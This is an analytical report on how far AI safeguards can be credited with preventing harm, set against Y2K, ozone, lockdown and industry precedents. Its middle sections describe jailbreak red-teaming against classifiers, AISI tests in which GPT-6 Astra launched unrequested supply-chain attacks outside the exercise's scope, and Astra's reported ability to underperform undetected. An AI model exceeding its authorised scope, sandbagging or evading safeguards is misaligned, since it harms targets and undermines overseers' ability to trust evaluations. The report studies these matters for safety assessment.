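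Quiggin thinks the events of 1999 should have reassured everyone. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their software already had to handle the new date. Gartner, a consultancy, expected 35% of failures in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000, which meant nearly twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Because nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin argued that the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

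By the rule of three, however, a year without failures is compatible with up to three expected failures, if failures are rare and independent. Multiplying by 65/35 gives an upper limit of about 5.6 critical failures from January onwards. That is far below the predictions of general collapse, so the quiet year was informative. But many organisations were repairing their systems throughout 1999, so the quiet year is better evidence of the risk with repairs than without them. The failures might also not have been independent, because a single faulty product could fail in thousands of places at once.

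Some failures occurred after the date change. Thomas lists 15 reported shutdowns of nuclear reactors. He also describes how pathology software at nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down syndrome screening results. A health visitor noticed the pattern only after an unusual number of babies had been born with the condition.

The evidence suggests that Y2K posed a moderate danger, that repairs to critical systems reduced it, and that a great deal of other spending achieved little. A more precise assessment is difficult because governments made little effort to find out. Australia's report on an estimated A$12 billion of public and private spending was 17 pages long and had no cost-benefit analysis. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) found little discussion of whether the worldwide spending had been justified. The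 usual answer was that it had been worthwhile "just to be on the safe side". Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

### The ozone layer

The credit is much clearer for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in repeating cycles. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited production of CFCs and similar substances, and later amendments ended most of that production.

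Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without limits on ozone-depleting substances. They assumed that nobody had recognised the danger and that production grew by 3% a year from 1974, reaching nearly 15 times its starting level by 2065. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The midday sun on a clear summer day at northern middle latitudes would then cause noticeable sunburn in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

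The assumed growth rate was conservative in one respect, since CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974. But the scenario also assumes that people would have kept increasing production for decades as the ozone layer disappeared. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict how high CFC concentrations would have risen. The 67% figure therefore depends on one assumed path, and slower growth would have delayed the losses.

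There are good reasons to trust the simulated link between the chemicals and the ozone. Laboratory measurements had confirmed the chemistry. With actual emissions, the model reproduced past observations of ozone and chlorine well, though it produced slightly too much ozone and kept the winter winds around Antarctica too cold and too persistent. A second, simpler model gave similar results for the avoided world. Newman and colleagues list some limits, including that they fixed sea temperatures in advance and left out chemical reactions in the lower atmosphere.

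A model can match past observations and still be wrong about why ozone recovered, so later researchers looked for evidence that only falling chemical levels would produce. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Wang, Solomon and colleagues calculated how a recovery caused by the decline in ozone-depleting substances should vary by month and altitude. Other influences on ozone, such as the weather or greenhouse gases, would not be expected to leave the same pattern. The team found the pattern in satellite observations since 2005 and separated it from natural variation. Solomon told MIT News that the team had 95% confidence in the recovery.

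It is less certain that the Montreal Protocol caused the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals than that the cuts helped protect the ozone layer. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch argued that countries' cuts in the late 1980s matched what each would have done in its own interest. National income and two measures of a country's preferences explained most of the differences in cuts between countries. If they were right, the early treaty recorded voluntary cuts rather than causing them.

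Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that much of the emissions data were estimates that overstated the cuts. When he used the figures that countries had reported to the United Nations, the data no longer supported the simple relationship between income and cuts. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. The simulation by Newman and colleagues cannot settle this dispute because it removes both the scientific warning of 1974 and the treaty of 1987, and so measures the value of the whole response.

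### COVID-19 lockdowns

In 2020 Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated how many deaths government measures had prevented in 11 European countries during the first wave of COVID-19. They used reported deaths to estimate the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. They then compared the actual epidemic up to 4 May with a hypothetical one in which governments had done nothing. *The coronavirus response* quotes their main results, that the measures averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) and that lockdowns reduced transmission by 81%.

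About 370 million people live in the 11 countries, so 3.1 million deaths would be roughly 0.8% of the population, close to the toll expected if the virus had infected almost everyone. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that, without government orders, people would have kept up their normal contacts even as hospitals filled. The published range does not account for uncertainty about that assumption.

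The model also assumed that people's behaviour changed only when a government introduced a measure. Suppose people grew frightened and stayed at home more each day, so the reproduction number fell steadily from 3 to 0.9 over three weeks. If the government closed schools, banned events and ordered a lockdown during those weeks, the model would attribute the whole decline to these measures, even if they had no effect. Sweden, one of the 11 countries, never imposed a general lockdown, but its first wave also subsided. A model of this kind has to attribute that decline to milder measures.

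Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, made the related criticism that the reproduction number must fall as an epidemic spreads, even if behaviour doesn't change, because fewer people remain to be infected. This effect was probably small in spring 2020. If everyone mixes equally, two thirds of the population must be immune before the number falls from 3 to 1, but a national antibody survey found that only about 5% of people in Spain had been infected. Voluntary caution is a more plausible alternative to lockdown as an explanation for the fall.

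Comparisons between countries gave much smaller estimates. *Are Lockdowns Effective in Managing Pandemics?*, a review critical of lockdowns, argues that the evidence for them came largely from comparing real events with forecasts from untested models. It cites an analysis of 130 countries, which estimated that closing schools and workplaces early saved about 1.5 lives a day per million people. Over three months that would be 135 lives per million, whereas the Imperial estimate comes to more than 8,000. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different countries and measures, but they differ about sixtyfold, which is too much to treat either as a measurement of what governments achieved.

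Flaxman and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not identify the separate effects of measures other than lockdown, because governments had introduced them within days of one another. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state nevertheless used the article in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. Fewer contacts mean fewer infections, but it is unclear how much of the reduction in contacts came from the law. The law's contribution is similarly unclear in the history of CFCs.

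### Voluntary programmes in the chemical industry

Voluntary programmes are easier to study than pandemics, because researchers can compare companies that join with companies that do not. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The 33/50 programme was named after its targets, a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for missing the targets, and they met the second one a year early.

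Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and credited the programme with a significant reduction in releases, after controlling for the characteristics that made a company likely to join. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, questioned this finding because emissions had already been falling.

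The agency measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began, so its figures included any decline already under way. If releases had fallen by 10% a year from 1988, they would have been 34% lower by 1992 and 52% lower by 1995, enough to meet both targets without the programme.

Law also contributed to the total. Governments were already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, under the Montreal Protocol because both destroy ozone. A voluntary programme could therefore appear to succeed partly because of a binding limit.

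Responsible Care, another programme, began after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main trade association of American chemical manufacturers required members to follow the programme's safety and environmental codes, but at first set no explicit penalties for those that ignored them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

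That result does not show that the codes made companies dirtier. Companies with worse problems may have had more reason to join, or members may have benefited from the programme's reputation without doing what it required. Either way, membership was a poor guide to what a company did. The studies of both programmes also tested the effect of making a pledge, which can be small even when the promised equipment or practice works well, because a company can sign without adopting it.

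### Who notices prevention

According to the preparedness paradox, people give prevention too little credit, and there is evidence of this in elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with later presidential votes. The party in power gained votes where it had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. The paper estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending saved about $15 in future damage.

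A study of votes cannot show why people responded this way. Some may have noticed the preparations and judged them useless. Others may not have noticed them, since a relief payment is easier to see than a stronger drain. If visibility is the reason, publishing the results of a precaution might change how voters respond.

Experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that people can misjudge danger even when someone describes it to them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked participants, including NASA staff, to rate the manager of an uncrewed space mission, who made the same several poor decisions in three versions of the story. The mission succeeded in one version, and the spacecraft was lost in another. In the third, the spacecraft developed a serious fault and survived only because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the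 sun. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and much higher than the one who lost the spacecraft.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People became more complacent about hurricanes after hearing that a house had come through a storm unharmed, but more willing to protect themselves when the description emphasized how narrowly it had escaped damage. People may respond to AI incidents in either way. AI as Normal Technology observes that the hacks by AI agents in summer 2026 received far less attention than the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned of human extinction. The newsletter attributes this to hacks being in the news every day and to these hacks having caused no known harm to ordinary people.

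People responsible for prevention often make the opposite mistake. Quiggin explains that before Y2K, an official who opposed full repairs would have received little thanks for saving money and much blame, perhaps in court, if a system had failed. An official who recommended full repairs ran almost no risk, because they could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. AI developers have a similar incentive to credit their own safeguards. Evidence that the public tends to undervalue prevention is therefore no reason to accept a developer's account of what its safeguards prevented.

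### Which conditions AI meets

Of these cases, ozone has the strongest evidence that prevention worked, because scientists could measure each step between the chemical and the harm. With AI, they can measure only some of the steps, because nobody has observed those that lead from a dangerous answer to a catastrophe. Any estimate of the deaths that a safeguard prevented would therefore rest on assumptions at least as uncertain as those about what would have happened in Europe without lockdowns.

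Individual precautions are easier to test in AI than in some earlier cases. Nobody could rerun the spring of 2020 without a lockdown, and there is no second atmosphere to use for comparison. But a developer can give the same requests to a model with and without a safeguard, much as Chrysler could move the clocks at one plant. Such a test can separate the effects of refusal training and classifiers even when the developer introduced both on the same day. Like the Chrysler test, it covers only one system and doesn't show how far harm would spread beyond it.

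Comparison groups also exist for AI, since some companies protect their models better than others and people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. But the groups affect each other, as countries did before Y2K. If one company publishes a safety technique and a less careful rival adopts it, the rival's record improves and the first company's precautions look less important. Displacement has the opposite effect, because a criminal blocked by one company may turn to a less protected model, and the difference in harm between the two models is then larger than the harm the block prevented.

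AI falls furthest short of the condition that independent measurement began before the precaution did. American factories were already reporting their toxic releases before the 33/50 programme, so outsiders could check whether the decline had started earlier. AI developers hold most records of how people use their models, and there is no comparable public series from the years before safeguards. Toxic releases were also already falling, which made the programme look more effective than it was. AI models, by contrast, are becoming more capable, so a steady number of serious incidents could hide the effect of a safeguard that was working well.

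Evidence about AI models is also needed sooner. Wang and colleagues published their fingerprint of ozone recovery 38 years after governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. Developers replace their leading AI models within months, so if a test takes years, few people will still be using the model when the results come out.

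## Experiments that switch safeguards on and off

Researchers can measure a safeguard's effect by having the same model do the same tasks with and without it.

Developers can run a model without its usual safeguards by using a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer every request, or by switching off the normal model's classifiers. Comparing the normal model with the helpful-only version measures the combined effect of refusal training and classifiers, while switching off the classifiers measures only what they add to refusal training.

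Researchers typically ask a model dangerous questions and score how detailed its answers are. This measures how much help the model gives, but not the harm that would follow.

### What the two-armed tests found

In an early experiment, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics and used it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks each request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.

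The researchers then tried jailbreaks held back from the classifiers' training. The system refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. The classifiers account for about 85% of the refusals, by the formula for the probability of necessity.

The size of that effect depends on the requests. People design jailbreaks to get past refusal training, so a low refusal rate without classifiers is expected. The classifiers would probably add much less if everyone asked for the same information directly. A fixed set of attempts is also easier to stop than an attacker who changes tactics after each failure.

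Anthropic had therefore also invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack an earlier prototype and find its weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of them got all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave, although some extracted harmful information.

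In this experiment, the unguarded model served only as the standard for a full answer. No comparable group attacked a version without classifiers, so the result does not show how large the classifiers' effect was.

The classifiers that produced the 95% figure increased refusals on Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The prototype that withstood human attackers for 3,000 hours refused many more harmless requests, so the two results should not be combined as if they described one system.

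A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several newer designs the same way. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single method got answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
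| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer designs look about twice as robust, but the counts are small. If the designs in the top two rows were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the newer one about a quarter of the time. The older design also protected a different Claude model, and the team changed the questions and rewards before testing the design in the bottom row.

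Cunningham and colleagues then built a version for everyday use. Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on it and found fewer high-risk weaknesses per query than in any of the other designs. No attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. When the team ran this version on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 system.

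Serious misuse is rare, so most of those refusals would probably block legitimate requests. They would also affect some users more than others, because a virologist is much more likely to set off the classifiers than someone asking for a recipe. Anthropic exempts some users after vetting them manually, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

Experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the newer two-stage design, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

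Jailbreaking a model can also make its answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its score fell from 74% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32% under another. Counting every successful jailbreak as full access to an unguarded model would therefore exaggerate what some attackers gain.

OpenAI's tests of refusal training are harder to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, reports jailbreak tests run without the model's production classifiers. OpenAI acknowledges that these tests cover only one layer of protection. It compares Astra with earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, not with an otherwise identical Astra that lacks the training.

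Some of the improvements are large. In tests that hid malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold fall in failures. OpenAI also reports fewer refusals of harmless requests, so Astra did not improve simply by refusing more of everything.

Better safety training is a likely reason, but the models also differ in capability and in the rest of their training. One set of jailbreak tests also favoured Astra, because OpenAI had generated the prompts with automated attackers tasked with defeating its earlier models. OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used to train Astra.

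A safeguard for an open-weight model has to keep working when users try to remove it, so comparing the model once with and without it is not enough. In October 2026 AISI assessed one such safeguard, filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, but said its effect might not survive further training.

### Tests with the safeguards off

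Some of the most alarming results of 2026 come from single-armed tests, in which researchers switch a safeguard off and do not repeat the tasks with it on. Switching the safeguard off makes sense when the aim is to measure a model's underlying capability, which OpenAI says is why AISI disabled the cyber classifiers in some of its hacking tests.

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it in a simulated security exercise with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions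 to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

AISI notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. But the test included no matching runs with the classifiers on, so we don't know whether they would have stopped all of these attacks or very few. The 29.2% rate comes from runs with the classifiers off, so it is not an estimate of how often the public version of Astra attacks anyone.

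The test also lacked human oversight. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and a person might have refused. Instead, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A fuller experiment would vary the classifiers and the human reply separately to measure how much each contributes.

Even with only one arm, the test is evidence against a very low intrinsic hazard. An unguarded model attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, and the newest model did so most often. The main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. But AISI thinks the model might also attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and agents had already targeted real people and organisations in AISI's July runs on the live internet.

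In December 2026 AISI published a capability test called Zero Energy, in which models try to take control of the research systems in a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A variant of the calculation behind the rule of three gives a lower limit of 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate, because 12 successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time if the rate were any lower.

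That limit applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Some Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much more a human attacker could achieve with the models than without them.

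A single-arm test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. AISI points out that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to. If a model did this on its own, researchers could wrongly conclude that it lacked the abilities it was hiding.

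### A laboratory trial of AI help

For biological weapons, the most direct evidence of hazard comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a kind that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

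Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. At the success rate seen without AI, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other outcomes suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence after the trial and estimated that AI raised the chance of success in a typical task 1.4-fold. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI made success less likely.

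The models had no safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues describe them as the developers' current models, not as helpful-only versions, so refusal training was probably still active. But the tasks were ordinary laboratory work and probably gave the models little reason to refuse, so the safeguards are unlikely to explain the small effect.

If AI adds little to what a novice can do with the internet, then blocking its help with refusals and classifiers does little to explain why no novice had used AI to cause a biological catastrophe by mid-2025. To that extent, the trial supports the low-hazard explanation.

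The support doesn't extend to later models. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last few weeks. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and later models may not make the same mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic rated Sonnet 4 as noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than its newer Opus 4.6. It protected Opus 4.6 with real-time classifiers and gave Sonnet 4 less extensive protection, including refusal training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

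The trial also provides little evidence about people with more skill. A trained biologist is more likely to notice when a model is wrong and to know what to ask next. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. A trial with a third group using models with classifiers on could measure both uplift and how much of it the classifiers remove.

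### From a test result to averted harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use one to estimate real-world risk from the results of safeguard tests.

The developer first has a red team try to get the guarded model to fulfil a representative set of dangerous requests, and records how long each member needs to get past the safeguards. If the developer has tested account bans separately, it adds the time a banned user would lose. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work without the model, and how long novices keep trying. They also use tests of the unguarded model to estimate how much it would speed up the work.

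In this calculation, a safeguard reduces risk by slowing people down. For example, suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use 10 a day. With an unguarded model, this takes 10 days. If getting past the safeguards takes half a day per answer, the same progress takes 60 days, and an attacker who would give up after 30 never gets there. The general rule is:

P_guarded(r/Q + E) = P_unguarded(r/Q)

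Here P is the chance of success after a given time, r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker can use per day, and E is the total time spent evading safeguards. The developer averages P over how long different attackers persist. It multiplies this average by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to get the yearly harm that the guarded model adds.

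Clymer and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions and acknowledge that some are false. For instance, they assume that the number of attempts stays fixed, even though a helpful model might encourage more people to try. They also assume that time is the only thing the model changes.

The test result can also go out of date when someone publishes a new jailbreak. In one of their simulations, safeguards suddenly stop working and the risk passes the developer's limit three months later. A developer that kept testing and could respond within a month would have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The three-month delay depends on example settings and assumes an attack that takes weeks or months to prepare. If an attacker could do serious damage after a few requests, the developer might have no time to respond.

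A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how much each part of the estimate matters. Suppose people make 40 serious attempts each year to cause large-scale harm. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success without AI and an 8% chance with an AI model that has no safeguards.

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 2.00 |
| Unguarded model | 8% | 3.20 |
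| Safeguard blocks 90% of the model's help | 5.3% | 2.12 |
| Same safeguard, but attackers find half the blocked help elsewhere | 6.65% | 2.66 |

The unguarded model adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success. A safeguard that blocks 90% of this help cuts the increase to 0.3 points, which prevents 1.08 successes a year. That is only a third of the total, because two successes a year would have occurred without any AI.

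The safeguard would avert 1.08 successes if attackers could not get the blocked help elsewhere. If displacement lets them recover half of that help from another model or tool, their chance of success rises again by 1.35 points, and the safeguard averts only 0.54 successes. One developer achieves this smaller benefit while others offer the same help.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it assesses its own models. It estimates both the "marginal" risk they add to the risk from other developers' systems and the "absolute" risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. By the marginal measure, a developer whose rivals have weak safeguards could drop its own with little apparent effect. If every developer reasoned this way, attackers could get the help from any of them.

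The 90% is the input in the example that on/off tests come closest to measuring, but only for the attacks that researchers tried. Blocking 90% of requests also does not necessarily block 90% of the help an attacker could get. An attacker who could keep retrying, with an independent 10% chance each time, would have about a 90% chance of getting through within 22 tries. Account bans can stop the retries, and Clymer and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring the time an attacker needs.

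A trial like that of Hong and colleagues can measure part of the increase in the chance of success from 5% to 8%. This 1.6-fold increase is close to their estimate of 1.4 for a typical task, but a real attack involves many tasks and the trial used older models. If AI instead raised the chance of success 2.62-fold, the top of their range, the safeguard would avert 2.9 successes a year without displacement. At the bottom of the range, AI would make attackers less successful, so the safeguard would have no help to block.

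Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success without AI, and the share of blocked help that attackers find elsewhere. Developers' monitoring records can show some of this displacement, but they do not cover what a banned user does with another company's model.

The share of help blocked is the best-measured input, but it has the least influence on the result. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases the number of successes averted from 1.08 to 1.14 a year, while reducing the number of attempts from 40 to 4 cuts that number to 0.11.

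The clean record can rule out some of the guesses. If every successful attempt caused a catastrophe, 40 attempts a year with a 5.3% chance of success each would leave only about a one in 6,000 chance of four clean years. Real attempts must be much rarer or less likely to succeed. With 0.4 attempts a year and the other inputs unchanged, the chance of four clean years would be about 92%. The safeguard would then avert one catastrophe about every 93 years, or one every 185 years if attackers found half the blocked help elsewhere.

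## Comparisons between models and periods with unequal safeguards

A natural experiment is a comparison that researchers find rather than set up. For AI safeguards, the ideal one would compare two equally capable models with similar users, only one of which had the safeguard. Real pairs of models usually differ in other ways too. But these comparisons include real attackers and victims, whom a developer's tests leave out.

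### The unguarded group

Open-weight models come closest to a large group of models without safeguards, since users can remove the refusals and run private copies. The developer cannot withdraw those copies, so release is also permanent, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out.

The safeguards that come with these models do little to stop testers. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an outside security firm, Irregular, had a similar result. GLM-5.3 refused none of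 the firm's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Some developers now try to remove dangerous skills before release. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, filtered out cyber material when training its Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Nobody had independently verified the figures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the filtering offset only part of the improvement from one generation to the next.

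How much we can learn from models without safeguards depends on how capable they are. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. An earlier entry in its *Open-weight models* put the lag at about three months. The gap on Epoch AI's general capability index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The newest estimate for hacking is a lag of 6-7 months, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a shorter lag for the same model.

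| Who measured it | Published | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | About 4 months |
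| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6–7 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on hacking, so by its tests the open models were catching up. All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

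The lag between closed and open models supports an argument that the models' intrinsic hazard is low. If open models can now do what the best closed models could do half a year ago, anyone can have that capability without safeguards. No catastrophe has followed, so it seems the safeguards on the closed models were not what prevented one at that level of capability.

Suppose, as before, that the yearly risk is 0.1% if the hazard is low, and 20% without safeguards if the hazard is high. Even with a high hazard, six months of unguarded access would pass without a catastrophe 89% of the time (0.8^0.5). A quiet half year is therefore weak evidence of a low hazard, shifting the odds only from 1:1 to about 1.12:1 in its favour. Still, the same shift would take about 110 quiet years with safeguards. Two quiet years without safeguards would shift the odds to 1.56:1.

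The calculation assumes that the open model is as capable as the closed one, that it attracts the same attackers, and that they use it without delay. Defenders of safeguards can dispute each assumption.

### What a quiet record covers

The absence of a catastrophe involving open models is evidence only about the level of capability those models have reached. CAISI judged in 2026 that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when Z.ai released it, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different assessment.

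The record of capable open models is also short. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from summer 2026, are the first open models truly capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models profitable. Commercial usefulness differs from usefulness to an attacker, but a model that cannot finish an ordinary programming job is unlikely to carry out a long intrusion.

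This reply limits the sceptic's conclusion without refuting it. By autumn 2026, anyone could use a model without safeguards that was roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models had been early in the year. A developer that credits its safeguards with preventing a catastrophe at that level of ability needs to explain why none happened once people could get the same ability without safeguards. The sceptic cannot extend the conclusion to Astra or to biology. AISI warns that its tests support no inference about capabilities other than hacking.

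Attackers also need time to make use of a new model, though for hacking they may not need much. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing that same month how easy it was to jailbreak. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build a working attack on each of six Firefox releases. It succeeded every time, once within 12 hours, for about $1,000 in computing costs per release. The whole project cost more than $100,000, but that included a realistic offline environment that a criminal might not need.

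If an attack takes days to prepare, several months without a known attack are informative, although victims can take months to discover an intrusion. The same period is much less informative about biological weapons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks and covered only some of the steps for making a virus, so someone who began a serious project when GLM-5.3 appeared could still be working on it.

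Attackers might also choose a stronger closed model over a weaker open one, even if they have to get around its safeguards. The lack of serious incidents involving open models would then reflect how few serious attackers use them. Saxe argues the opposite in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He thinks most cybercrime is not held up by any single difficult task, and that criminals could gain a lot from agents that help with many tasks and run privately. Open models may also attract criminals because they are cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

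There is little direct evidence of whether attackers prefer open or closed models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent is software that directs a model, and that model can be closed, so the finding doesn't show that the attackers preferred open models. If serious attackers do choose closed models, they must expect to get past the safeguards often enough to make the effort worthwhile, which makes it harder to credit safeguards with the absence of a catastrophe.

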